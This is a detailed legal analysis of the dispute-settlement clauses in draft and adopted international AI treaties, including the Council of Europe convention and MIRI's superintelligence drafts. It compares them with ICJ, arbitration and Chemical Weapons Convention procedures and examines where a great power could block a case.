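# Dispute settlement between states in draft AI treaties, and the collapse of the WTO Appellate Body

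## How states settle disputes under a treaty

Dispute settlement is the set of procedures governments use to resolve disagreements about what a treaty means or how it applies. Most large treaties set out these procedures in a separate article, called the dispute clause. Researchers and campaigners have also written dispute clauses into their draft treaties on artificial intelligence. Some drafts require only talks, some have the governing council of a new AI agency decide the dispute, and others send it to an existing court or to arbitration.

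Draft AI treaties list the dispute clause among their safeguards against abuse because the treaties would create powers that someone could abuse. Parties would open their data centres to foreign inspectors and accept limits on chips, and some drafts permit force against dangerous AI development. A government could falsely accuse a commercial rival of a violation to get inspectors into its buildings, and the accused state would need somewhere to contest the charge. A state may complain about another state, for instance that it is hiding a data centre, or about the inspection agency, for instance that its inspectors took trade secrets. *Article VI*, a commentary by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 covers both kinds of complaint in a single article.

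Either safeguard is of little use if the strongest members can disable it, so the main thing to check in any clause is where a great power could stop a case.

### Consent and the dispute clause

An international court or tribunal has jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a case, only if the states on both sides consent. A domestic court, by contrast, can try an unwilling defendant. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, trace this difference to the freedom states have kept to choose how they settle their disputes. They must do so peacefully, but a state that prefers diplomacy has no duty to accept a judge.

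The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague, works on this basis. All 193 UN members are parties to its Statute, according to a 2025 UN budget document, but that alone doesn't allow other states to sue them there. A state can also declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has made the same declaration. Iceland did so in February 2026, bringing the total to 75, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Vermeer and Akande trace the optional system to an old compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted a court with compulsory jurisdiction over every state, and the leading great powers, which preferred to decide whether to accept it case by case or treaty by treaty.

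A dispute clause gets around this by getting states' consent before they know who will be accusing whom. Lawyers call it a compromissory clause when it gives a court or tribunal jurisdiction. A state that ratifies the treaty also accepts the court's jurisdiction, so another party can later start a case alone, even if the respondent objects by then. Most ICJ cases rest on advance consent of some kind. Of the 150 cases between states that reached the Court up to December 2019, 111 were brought by one state acting alone on that basis, and in 59 of these the state relied on a clause in a treaty about a particular subject.

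*The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) examines 236 treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. Of these, 178 have a dispute clause, and 140 let one party take a dispute to a third party without the other's agreement. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang had expected far fewer treaties to allow this, because China, the Soviet Union and the United States had openly objected to compulsory jurisdiction. The figure of 140 somewhat overstates the system's strength, since it includes procedures that end in only a recommendation, and 59 of the 140 treaties let a state opt out of the procedure altogether.

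The words "shall" and "may" in a draft treaty are a poor guide to whether a state can refuse to have a dispute go to the ICJ. That depends on who can start the case. Under the 1985 convention against apartheid in sports, disputes "shall" go to the ICJ, but only if both sides consent, so the respondent can refuse. Under a 1956 convention on road haulage, disputes "may" go there at the request of any one party, so the respondent cannot refuse.

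### From negotiation to judgment

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter contains the standard list of peaceful means for settling disputes: negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, and resort to regional bodies. The parties to any dispute that could endanger peace must try these means first, and may choose which to use. The list runs roughly in order of how much control the parties give up, from least to most.

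States give up no control in a negotiation, because no third party takes part and either side can let the talks fail. Many treaties require a state to attempt negotiation before it can go to court. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang think courts have made this requirement easy to meet. That is usually true, but in 2011 the ICJ dismissed Georgia's case against Russia because Georgia had not tried to negotiate over the matters it was suing about.

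Good offices and mediation bring in an outsider. Someone who offers good offices gets the parties talking, and a mediator also suggests terms. In conciliation, which is more formal, a commission studies the dispute and recommends a settlement. The parties can reject whatever these outsiders propose.

The next option is to refer the dispute to a treaty body, in which the member states themselves sit. It may be an assembly of all the parties or, as in some AI drafts, a small executive council. Some treaty bodies decide the dispute, while others can only recommend a solution. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the organs of the test-ban treaty have no power to impose one. In either case, the governments judging the dispute have allies and trade interests, and Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang find it odd that negotiators would prefer them to neutral lawyers. Agreements on commodities such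 as grain regularly give disputes to a treaty body. The founders of the International Criminal Court also chose this method, as a compromise, after campaign groups objected that letting an outside tribunal rule on the court's own statute would undermine the court's authority.

Arbitration takes the decision out of politics and gives it to a tribunal, whose award the parties accept as binding. The parties set up the tribunal for one dispute and usually choose its members. Arbitration is the most common procedure that one state can start alone, used in 43 per cent of the 140 treaties, compared with 24 per cent for the ICJ, 16 per cent for conciliation and 9 per cent for treaty bodies. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), an office in The Hague that supports such tribunals, handled 251 cases in 2025, though that total includes cases that companies bring against states.

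The ICJ stands at the top because it is already in place when a dispute arises. It has 15 judges with nine-year terms, and its judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. Treaty-makers have nonetheless become less willing to use it. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang found only one treaty since 1990 whose main procedure lets a state take another to the ICJ without its further agreement. The Court can also give an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from an authorised international body and normally binds nobody. A complaint against an agency can reach the Court only this way, since only states can be parties to a case there.

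One treaty often contains several of these steps. *Article 11* of the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), begins with negotiation. If that fails, the parties may jointly ask for good offices or mediation. Each state may also declare, on joining or later, that it accepts arbitration, the ICJ or both as compulsory. Where two states have not accepted the same procedure, the dispute goes to a conciliation commission, whose award the parties need only "consider in good faith". In practice, hardly any states accept the binding options. Under the 1992 biodiversity convention, which has a similar system, Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang counted 5 states out of 196 that had done so.

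### Disputes and inspections

A dispute clause covers disagreements between parties over what a treaty obligation means or how it applies. Separate procedures, such as reports, inspections and reviews by the agency, establish whether a party has done what it promised.

Under a hypothetical AI treaty, every party must declare any data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips. State B has three neighbouring buildings with 6,000 chips each, joined by fast cables, and has declared none of them. State A accuses B of hiding a data centre. Inspectors can count the chips and trace the cables, but finding all 18,000 chips may not settle the dispute, because B does not deny having them. B says it has three small data centres, and the treaty covers only large ones. The treaty therefore needs a dispute clause to establish how the meaning of "data centre" will be decided.

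Treaty drafters have reason to keep dispute settlement separate from inspections. If a pending dispute could suspend an inspection, a state could file one when inspectors requested visas and gain months to move its chips. The test-ban treaty prevents this. Its article on disputes does not affect its articles on inspections and remedies, so no state can invoke the dispute article to avoid or delay an inspection, as the Federation of American Scientists explains.

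The dispute clause in the 1948 Genocide Convention covers the treaty's "fulfilment" as well as its meaning, so a state can ask the ICJ to find that another has broken it. By contrast, some human rights treaties have elaborate complaint procedures but no dispute clause. Most disarmament treaties have a dispute clause, but Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang found that the majority do not let one state force another to submit a dispute to a third party. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because a treaty limiting chips and data centres would closely resemble an arms control treaty.

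### Four points at which a state can stop a case

Suppose State A now wants a ruling that State B's three buildings are one data centre. B has four chances to block the ruling and needs to succeed only once.

B can withhold or withdraw its consent. The simplest way is never to join the treaty. President Donald Trump took roughly this position in September 2026, when he told the UN that the United States would not join global regulation of AI (Agence France-Presse, *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*, 2026). B can also join the treaty but opt out of its dispute clause, which is common. When Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang counted, 40 of the 178 parties to the 2003 UN convention against corruption had opted out, including China and the United States. Consent can also run out, as it has for Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador, which the United Nations register of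 states that have accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction now lists in brackets. B would have to act early, though. Under the 1992 climate convention, a state that revokes its acceptance of the ICJ remains bound for three months after giving notice, and pending cases continue unless both sides agree otherwise.

Even if B has consented, it can prevent the tribunal from being formed. Suppose the treaty provides for three arbitrators, one appointed by each side and a chair whom both sides choose together. If B appoints nobody and agrees to no chair, A is left with one arbitrator and no tribunal. The conciliation commission in the ozone convention has this weakness, since each party appoints its own members and both must choose the chair. The usual solution is an appointing authority, a person or office that names members when a party refuses to. Under a 2003 agreement on Asian highways, for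 example, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a conciliator if the two have failed to agree on one within three months. It is harder for a state to keep seats vacant on a standing court. ICJ judges need an absolute majority in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı noted in *UN elects 5 judges to International Court of Justice for 9-year terms*, its report on the November 2026 election. The two bodies disagreed over the fifth seat that day until one candidate withdrew and another, Phoebe Okowa of Kenya, won both votes, but no single government could have left the seat vacant on its own.

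Even where a tribunal exists, B may be able to block its ruling if the ruling takes effect only once a meeting of governments adopts it. Whether B can do so depends almost entirely on the voting rule. Under positive consensus, a decision passes only if no member present objects, so B alone can block a ruling against it, even if the other 99 members of a 100-member body are present and approve. Under negative consensus, a decision passes unless every member present objects, so B would need all the others to object too, including A, which has just won and is very unlikely to do so. Under a two-thirds majority, with all 100 members voting, B needs 34 votes to block the ruling, which most states could not gather but a great power with many dependants perhaps could.

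A recusal rule, which bars a member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, has limited effect under positive consensus because a single ally of that member can still block the ruling. If a treaty also applies positive consensus to appointments, one member can disable the tribunal before it rules. The United States stopped the Appellate Body, the appeals tribunal of the World Trade Organization, this way in December 2019.

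Finally, if B loses, it can ignore the ruling and keep running the three buildings without declaring them. A state that wins at the ICJ may turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply, but the five permanent members, who include the United States, China and Russia, can veto any measure there, so each can block enforcement of a ruling against itself. Losing states still usually make every effort to comply, according to the *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which Switzerland and six other governments wrote and the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) publishes. The governments wrote it to persuade more states to accept the Court's jurisdiction, so it may overstate compliance.

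The ICJ has recently tried to make it more visible when states defy its orders. Under a rule in force since February 2026, the Court may ask the parties to report on how they have carried out its provisional measures, and it may publish those reports, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Provisional measures are interim orders that protect a party's rights while the case goes on. If the ICJ had ordered B to switch off the cables until judgment, A could at least point to a public record that B had not done so.

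## AI treaties that require only negotiation

A state can most easily stop a case when the treaty provides for no judge. The weakest dispute clauses require the two states only to negotiate, and any further step needs both to agree.

### A draft ban on dangerous AI

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil published a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations to develop, these being the basic calculations chips perform to train a model. The ban would apply to armies as well as companies, and parties would have to declare where they keep large numbers of advanced chips, but the draft has only one sentence on disputes.

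Article XII requires parties that disagree about the treaty's interpretation or application to consult each other, with a view to a settlement "by negotiation or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". It also refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists arbitration and judicial settlement among other methods, but the parties must agree on the method, so either one can refuse arbitration or judicial settlement. The only firm duty is to consult, and it has no deadline.

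The sentence on disputes in Miotti and Wasil's draft AI treaty matches the first paragraph of the dispute article in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. Miotti and Wasil left out the article's second paragraph, which allows the Meeting of States Parties to offer its good offices, call on the disputing states to start a procedure of their choice, and recommend a time limit for it. The Meeting cannot decide the dispute, but a state that refuses to proceed at least has to do so in front of the other members. The AI draft's yearly conference in Geneva could easily do the same job. The draft has the conference review the treaty's operation and computing limits, but gives it no stated role in disputes.

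Nobody knows how well even the fuller version would work against a great power, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

The AI draft has another route for complaints. Article II requires parties to report to the UN Security Council any suspicion that "an individual or group" is developing highly dangerous AI. State A can do this without State B's consent. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, can each veto any Council measure. The wording also fits a private company better than a government's own secret project. A later article requires parties to report any suspected noncompliance, but it doesn't specify a recipient.

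Miotti and Wasil leave the stronger enforcement mechanisms for later. Parties would promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency that would mainly enforce the treaty, and over a protocol for independent investigations on their territory. A great power that disliked outside judgment could join the treaty and then refuse to agree in those talks.

### The Council of Europe convention

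The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention commits its parties to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit chips or computing power.

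Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) covers disputes over the convention's interpretation or application. The parties concerned "shall seek a settlement" by negotiating or by using another peaceful method that they choose. One option is to take the dispute to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all states that have joined. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), they can turn to the Conference only by mutual consent, and must agree on any procedure they use. When the Conference helps with a dispute, it acts in a "non-binding, consultative capacity". An accused state can therefore refuse to discuss a dispute there, even though the Conference could only give advice.

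The Conference can also recommend how parties should interpret the convention, and an accused state might find this power harder to block. The recommendations aren't binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. Nothing in the convention requires the disputing states to consent before the Conference makes a recommendation. State A could presumably ask the Conference what a disputed term means as a general question, without mentioning State B.

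B could block the answer only if the voting rule allowed it, and that rule does not exist yet. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by positive consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so any one party could hold out for a rule that lets it block recommendations too. A also has no right to call a meeting. The Council's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and has to do so only if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, requests it.

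The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. If state A complained about an AI surveillance system, state B could call the system a security matter, and no court or committee would have the power to reject that claim.

Earlier drafts went a little further. Under the first, from June 2022 (Council of Europe, 2022), a joint meeting of the parties would first try to resolve a dispute. If it failed, the parties would seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, including binding arbitration or the ICJ, "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned". A working draft from July 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023) still had this wording, but in square brackets, which usually mean that negotiators have not agreed on a passage. It also had a new paragraph to stop the EU and its member states from using the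 article against each other.

The Council of Europe's December draft (2023) dropped arbitration and the ICJ. By March, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) listed the Conference as one option among several rather than the first step, and the article no longer included the paragraph on the EU. A more general provision elsewhere now lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves. The article barely changed between March and the final text in May.

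Removing arbitration and the ICJ had a limited effect, because every draft required both sides to agree to them, and two states that agree can go to arbitration or the Court whether or not a treaty mentions it. The change to the Conference's role probably mattered more. Until December 2023 the article was written on the assumption that the Conference would try to resolve a dispute before anything else happened, and B would have found it hard to keep the matter away from the other parties. Under the final text B can do so just by withholding its consent.

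The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet bind any state. The Dutch government's treaty database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from member states. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

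### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that it will be an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. The signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Brazil, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more states, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

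The ministry's announcement covers the organisation's aims and seat, but not how its members would settle a dispute.

Even a strong dispute settlement clause would not help with a dispute over AI between the United States and China, the one that worries people most. Magliveras (2026) compares the two countries' antagonism over AI to the Cold War. Of the two treaties, China has signed only the Shanghai agreement and the United States only the Council of Europe convention, so neither country could use either treaty to bring a complaint against the other.

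### What a duty to negotiate can achieve

Defenders of negotiation clauses argue that states join a treaty more readily if it cannot be used to take them to court. This is plausible for great powers, given their record on compulsory jurisdiction. The Council of Europe convention offers little support for the argument. Its weak article on disputes may have helped to win the American signature, but the convention has only one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature.

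A better argument for requiring only negotiation is that few security treaties require more. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang found that disarmament treaties rarely require states to take disputes to a third party, so Miotti and Wasil followed normal practice in that field.

Negotiation can also succeed against a great power, as it eventually did over a Soviet radar. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could raise complaints in a joint commission, but there was no judge to rule on them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet government insisted for years that this one was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar,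 after the United States had refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood.

That took six years, and the United States had something the Soviet Union wanted. A small state with a complaint against a great power usually has much less to offer or withhold.

Suppose the Miotti and Wasil draft is in force, and a company in State B trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. State A complains that this is five times the limit. But the draft defines a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one, and the company used 16-bit arithmetic, as developers commonly do to save time and memory. State B therefore argues that none of the company's operations count. The two governments agree on the facts and disagree only about what the treaty means, which is the sort of question a court could answer.

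A asks for consultations and B sends a delegation, which is nearly all that Article XII requires of it. A proposes arbitration, and B declines, as it is entitled to do. A then proposes the ICJ, and B declines again. The Court's general jurisdiction is unlikely to help A against a great power, since the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has accepted it. A can also report the company to the Security Council, where B may have a veto. B has stopped the case at the first of the four points where a state can do so, by never consenting to a judge.

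The negotiation clause may still help. B has to explain its reading to A, and A's companies could use the same loophole, so both governments might gain from closing it. They could agree on a conversion rate between 16-bit and 32-bit operations in a few weeks, whereas arbitrators might take years. And if B would have refused to join a treaty with a court, accepting the weak clause allowed A to get B's chip declarations and the leaders' hotline that the draft would set up.

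This depends on B wanting the limit to hold. If B mainly wants the model, negotiation works in its favor, because the company can finish a training run of a few months while the talks continue.

A's last resort is to withdraw. The draft lets a party do so on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and A makes that judgment alone. The threat might persuade B to comply, as American pressure worked in the radar dispute. But if A does leave, its companies are free of the limit too, and the treaty loses another member.

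The lack of a judge can hurt an innocent state just as much. If B's company had stayed well under the limit and A had invented the charge to damage a competitor, B would want a quick ruling to clear its name. But A could refuse arbitration as easily as B did and keep repeating the accusation.

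## Two superintelligence treaty drafts that make an executive council the judge

Under a negotiation clause, State B can defeat a complaint by rejecting every judge that State A proposes. A treaty can prevent this by naming the judge in advance. Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, name the treaty's Executive Council as the judge. Their dispute clauses are nearly identical, but their voting rules differ, so a great power would need several allies to stop a case under one draft and could probably stop it alone under the other.

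The earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book it accompanied, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Any state could join that treaty. Two months later, MIRI published a version for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) have since presented that version at a conference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To keep AI well short of that level, they ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips.

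The definitions would settle some disputes in advance. State B could not repeat its argument about 16-bit arithmetic, for example, because the drafts use the 16-bit operation as their standard unit. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not help B either, because the drafts count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. A judge would still have to decide other questions, such as which activities "materially advance" toward superintelligence and are therefore banned.

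### From complaint to penalty

Article XI lets any party raise a concern about another party's compliance, an ambiguous situation, or the misuse of Protective Actions, which are the measures, up to military force, that the drafts allow against dangerous AI development. The party raising the concern notifies the other party and informs the Executive Council and the head of the treaty's technical staff. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give a clarification within 5 days.

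If that doesn't resolve the issue, A may ask the Council to "assist in adjudicating and clarifying the concern". A doesn't need B's agreement, and B can't block the request by staying silent, since A can go to the Council as long as the issue is unresolved. Leaving the treaty would not help B much either, because withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, during which B would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters.

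The Council must share any relevant information it holds. It may also have the technical staff collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. A can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

If the Council determines that B broke the treaty, Article XI lists four measures it may take:

- require extra monitoring of B's AI activities, or restrictions on them
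- require B to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend that other parties take Protective Actions

The first two are orders to B, while the other two depend on what other governments decide to do.

Only the accused state faces deadlines. The Council has none for its ruling, even though the procedure is meant to be fast. The five days allowed for the accused state's first answer may also be too long. At the speed the drafts assume for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Real training runs are less efficient and might take three days, so B could finish a banned run on a hidden cluster before its first answer was due. The commentary on the book's treaty acknowledges that the deadline may need to be shorter.

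### The same council reviews the use of force

Under Article XII of the book's treaty, a party may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, other steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The later agreement has almost the same article.

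State A doesn't need a ruling before it attacks State B. It also doesn't have to prove B's intent, because both drafts assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. If B's company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, A needs credible evidence of the run and must show that force was necessary.

A must publicly state the purpose of the attack, its targets, and when it will end. Other parties, including B, may not retaliate against a "measured" action. The Executive Council then reviews the attack. If the Council finds that it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, the Council can use its Article XI powers against A.

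Those powers would do little for an innocent state. If state A bombs its data centre on false intelligence, the Council can reprimand A, call for sanctions or put A's own AI industry under closer monitoring. The list of measures is open-ended but doesn't mention compensation. The Council may also have recommended the attack it is reviewing.

States outside the treaty are worse off, because parties may attack them too and only parties can bring a complaint under Article XI. The Council would have to review such an attack without a complaint. Under the book's treaty, the Council would also report to the Conference of the Parties, a body that the agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't have.

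### Fifteen seats and majority votes

The book's Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council have permanent seats, and the Conference elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A few decisions, such as appointing the head of the technical staff, require two-thirds of the votes. The rest, including a finding that a state broke the treaty, require a majority.

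If all 15 members vote, eight votes are enough for a finding. If B is one of the five permanent members, it can vote on its own case, but it needs seven other members to vote with it to block a finding against it. The other four permanent members would not be enough, because the ten elected members could still supply the eight votes.

B would do better to keep members away from the meeting. The Council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten of fifteen, to meet. The ten elected members can meet without the five permanent ones, but if any six members stay away, the Council cannot decide anything. B therefore needs five allies to prevent a vote and seven to win one. The treaty has no penalty for staying away, and B could repeat the boycott at every meeting.

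It is also unclear how the Council should count a majority. A challenge inspection needs "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes however many members attend. Other decisions need only "a majority". If that means a majority of those present, six votes would be enough at a meeting of ten, so finding B guilty could take fewer votes than inspecting its data centre.

B must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile watch it and search anyone who leaves. But B can also delay the inspection by withholding approval of the inspectors, since both A and B must approve them. The agency is supposed to work with parties to keep lists of approved inspectors, which solves the problem if B has already approved enough people. If B has approved nobody, there is no inspection team, and the treaty has no appointing authority to choose one.

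A majority vote also makes false accusations more dangerous. Eight governments that wanted to hurt a competitor could find an innocent state in violation and order it to hand over its chips. An accused state without a seat on the Council would have no vote, and Article XI doesn't give it a right to attend the meeting.

### Two seats and a probable veto

In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, so they would judge any dispute between themselves.

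A challenge inspection requires "consensus of the Executive Council", and the accused state keeps its vote, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory.

Whether the accused can also veto a finding of violation is less certain. Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", but the agreement doesn't define "proactive" or specify whether it covers findings of violation. Under the next sentence, "proposed changes" fail without consensus, and that phrase fits new rules better than findings. But "proactive" may only distinguish decisions the Council takes itself from its vetoes over the technical staff, in which case a finding would need consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, describes the Council as governing by "unanimous consensus", so the accused can probably block a finding.

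The accuser would gain little even if the agreement were read as not requiring consensus for a finding. The agreement would then have no rule for making a finding, and a vote between two members who disagree would be tied.

MIRI also suggests that the Council may act as a "neutral arbitrator". It could do so in a dispute between two parties without seats, such as India and Brazil if both had joined. But they would have no vote, and the United States and China could together impose any of the four measures on either country. Adding India and Brazil to the Council would protect them, but under the consensus rule it would also give each a veto.

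The veto would weaken the review of force in the same way, making it a serious check only on states without a seat. If the United States bombed a data centre in another country, for example, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues' agreement depends less on rulings than the book's treaty does. Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. China can therefore stop a declared American run without making an accusation, and the United States can do the same in China. For declared projects, requiring both sides to agree favours caution.

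The agreement favours a country that breaks the rules by hiding a project. That country won't submit a secret training run to inspectors for approval, so the other country has to find it. Both countries are expected to use their own intelligence services for this, and both receive everything the technical staff learn. But if American satellites spot a suspicious building in China, the United States cannot send inspectors inside unless China agrees.

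### What the drafts changed in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The If Anyone Builds It commentary says that Article XI borrows from three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. The convention also has an Executive Council, which is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. MIRI copied the general procedure but changed several rules that affect how easily a great power can stop a case.

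Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days to answer questions, twice as long as the MIRI drafts allow. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council for further clarification, and the Council may have a group of experts report on the facts. After that, the accuser can request a special session of the Council, which the states involved may attend even if they have no seat on it. If the concern is still unresolved after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of the Conference, which meets if a third of the members support the request.

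On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom took this first step against Russia, asking for clarification over the death of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024. Germany (2026) told the Council that the case revealed a second, undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme. Russia met the deadline, as its answer was in circulation by 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). The answer did not end the matter. France sent the Council another note about the request on 4 May, 60 days after it was made, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

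Russia had no vote on the Council in this case. All 41 seats are elected, and Russia has failed three times in a row to win one, according to the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform (*Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*). The book's treaty would give Russia a permanent seat.

The rules on challenge inspections differ most. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it, which is fairly close to negative consensus. With the same threshold on a council of 15, B would need 12 votes to stop an inspection. Under the book's treaty, A instead needs eight votes to start one. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, A needs B's own consent if B is on the Council.

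Nobody knows how well the convention's stronger rule works. No state has requested a challenge inspection since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The convention also bars the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop an inspection. This recusal rule is narrow, since both can still vote later on whether a violation occurred. Neither MIRI draft has any recusal rule, while the council of the UN's civil aviation agency has a broader one for disputes between its members. MIRI could easily add one to the book's treaty. If A and B both had seats, 13 members would remain and seven votes would decide the case. In the two-member council, a recusal rule would leave nobody to judge a dispute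 between the United States and China, and if a third state accused the United States, China alone would judge the case.

On other matters of substance, *Article VIII* of the convention requires two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, though the Council usually works by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. The book's simple majority therefore makes it easier to rule against an accused great power than the convention does. If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, the convention requires them to treat it as one unless two-thirds decide otherwise. A similar rule in the agreement by Scher and colleagues would settle what happens when members disagree about the word "proactive".

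The convention's *Article XII* gives the main powers over penalties to the Conference, where every party has a vote. MIRI's commentary incorrectly says that the article lets the Executive Council recommend remedies, including sanctions. The Council can ask a state to remedy the situation by a deadline and can make recommendations to the Conference. The Conference can then suspend some of the state's rights or recommend collective measures, and it must refer especially grave cases to the UN. The book's treaty lets its Council order a state to surrender its chips without asking the Conference.

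In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to take a set of measures over its chemical weapons, and decided to recommend action by the Conference if Syria failed to do so, HSToday reported. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Russia opposed the decision but had no veto.

The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. The Conference needs two-thirds of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions, so 87 votes were enough. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have needed 91 votes and failed. The book's treaty uses "present and voting" in a paragraph on technical changes, but not in its general voting rule.

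The two steps took nine months, far too long to stop a training run that lasts a few weeks. It might be reasonable for an AI council to order a pause at once and leave lasting penalties, such as confiscating hardware, to all the members.

### Complaints about the council

Neither draft provides for an appeal. If the Council relied on weak evidence to order B to give up its chips, B could only ask the Council to reconsider. Article XI is also written for complaints by one party against another, so it has no clear procedure for a complaint that inspectors leaked trade secrets or that the Council exceeded its powers.

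The Conference in the book's treaty offers a little protection. It determines overall policy and considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it. It also elects half of the ten rotating members each year, so if the Council abused its powers, the Conference could gradually replace those ten, but not the five permanent members. But the treaty doesn't say that the Conference can overturn a finding. The Chemical Weapons Convention is clearer. It makes its Council responsible to its Conference and lets the Conference consider any question about the Council's powers.

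The commentary on Article XI says that parties are "encouraged to refer cases" to the ICJ. This may only describe Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mentions the Court, or it may express a hope for the AI treaty. Article XI doesn't mention the ICJ in either draft, and a state could not use the commentary to bring another state before the Court against its will.

### Speed and the great powers

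MIRI chose a council mainly for speed. According to the commentary, it hopes that parties will wait for a ruling before they use force if the procedure takes hours or days. Speed is a good reason to avoid a full case at the ICJ, which can take years. But it doesn't explain why there is no appeal afterwards, since an order to stop training could stay in force during an appeal.

The other reason is that a treaty without the great powers would fail. The book's commentary compares its five permanent seats to the position of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that treaty would probably have failed without them. Scher and colleagues start with only the two countries that lead in AI. A government might accept a council's judgment of its most secret projects if it had a veto, even if it would otherwise never let 14 other governments judge them.

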